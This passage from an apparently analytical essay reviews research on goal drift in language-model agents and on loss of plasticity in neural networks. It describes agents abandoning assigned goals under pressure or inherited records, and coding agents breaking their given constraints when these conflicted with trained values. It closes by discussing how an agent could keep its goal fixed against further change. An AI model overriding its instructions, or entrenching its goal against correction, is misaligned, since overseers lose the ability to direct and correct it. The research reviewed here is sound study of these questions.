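An agent can also lose track of its goal during one long task, without any change to its parameters. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The agents then came under pressure from emails and news articles to pursue the opposite aim, but were never ordered to change. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that went to stocks that suited the assigned goal. An agent that put 80% into them without the pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2.

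When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. More forceful instructions reduced the drift considerably, and the best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. In another version, the agents had to pursue one aim for a while as a means to the other. The longer they did so, the worse they were at switching back.

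Arike and colleagues found signs that this behavior arose because models increasingly copied the patterns in their own record as it grew longer, a habit that ends with the conversation. That is a simpler cause than the one behind the chess player who comes to love winning material, or behind the shards in Pope and Turner's theory, although the behavior looks similar.

Newer models drift much less on their own. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and several models from 2025. The newer models all held to the goal for 30 steps, but GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's record and had them take over from it. Several adopted its drift, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across versions of the test. After a long period with a different goal, many models recognised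 the correct goal and bought the right stocks with new money, but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

An agent with an unusual goal would often have to work from records left by agents with ordinary ones, so inherited drift would affect it more than most. Its goal may also be harder to keep if that goal conflicts with dispositions from earlier training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a constraint to follow during a series of programming tasks. The agents were much more likely to break a constraint if it conflicted with values they held strongly, such as security and privacy, than if it agreed with those values.

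This result comes closest to measuring the penalty for an unusual goal rather than the difficulty of keeping any goal. It applies particularly to skills-first learning, where the agent has its old dispositions before it acquires the goal. However, the agents' constraint came only from their instructions, so breaking it for the sake of a value could equally show that trained dispositions are durable. An unusual goal might benefit from the same asymmetry if it were itself the deeper disposition.

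### Whether the ability to learn lasts

The "paid once" argument holds only if the agent keeps its ability to learn as well as its goal. If the agent learns general skills first, it learns its goal-specific heuristics last, after most of its network's training. Those heuristics would be harder to learn if the network had by then lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned.

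Dohare and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), and published a later version in *Nature* in 2024. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of thousands of learning tasks, and found that standard methods could suffer a severe loss of plasticity. They also pointed to earlier work in which networks did worse on a task after preliminary training than without it. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that two standard methods, DQN and Rainbow, could stop learning when the Atari games they played kept changing.

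One cause is a common type of network unit, the ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. If a unit's input becomes negative for every example, it always outputs zero, and training no longer gives it any signal to change. A CReLU passes on the positive and negative parts of its input separately, so one of the two always responds. Replacing ReLUs with CReLUs in the Atari experiments reduced the loss of plasticity, but the agents still could not make good use of what they had learned in earlier games.

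*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) observes that purely linear networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, do not lose plasticity but can't represent anything complicated. As a compromise, it proposes passing each input through both a sine and a cosine. Where one of these curves is flat, the other is at its steepest, so a small change in the input always has an effect. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites other explanations and remedies, including work on dormant units, changes in the curvature of the error surface, and injecting plasticity into trained networks.

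Loss of plasticity affects agents with ordinary goals too, so it adds to the penalty for an unusual goal only if that goal requires more late learning. It seems a minor threat to an agent that specialises once. The language models in the misalignment experiments had already learned from vast amounts of text, and they still picked up new behaviour in about an hour. Dohare and colleagues needed long sequences of tasks to show how severe the loss could become. Those sequences are more like what a long-lived agent faces if it keeps meeting new kinds of problem.

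Such an agent faces a conflict between keeping its ability to learn and keeping its goal, because a remedy that leaves the whole network easy to change also applies to the goal. To keep the goal fixed while the rest of the network can still change, the agent would need something like a goal slot, or would have to keep rehearsing the goal alongside whatever else it learned.
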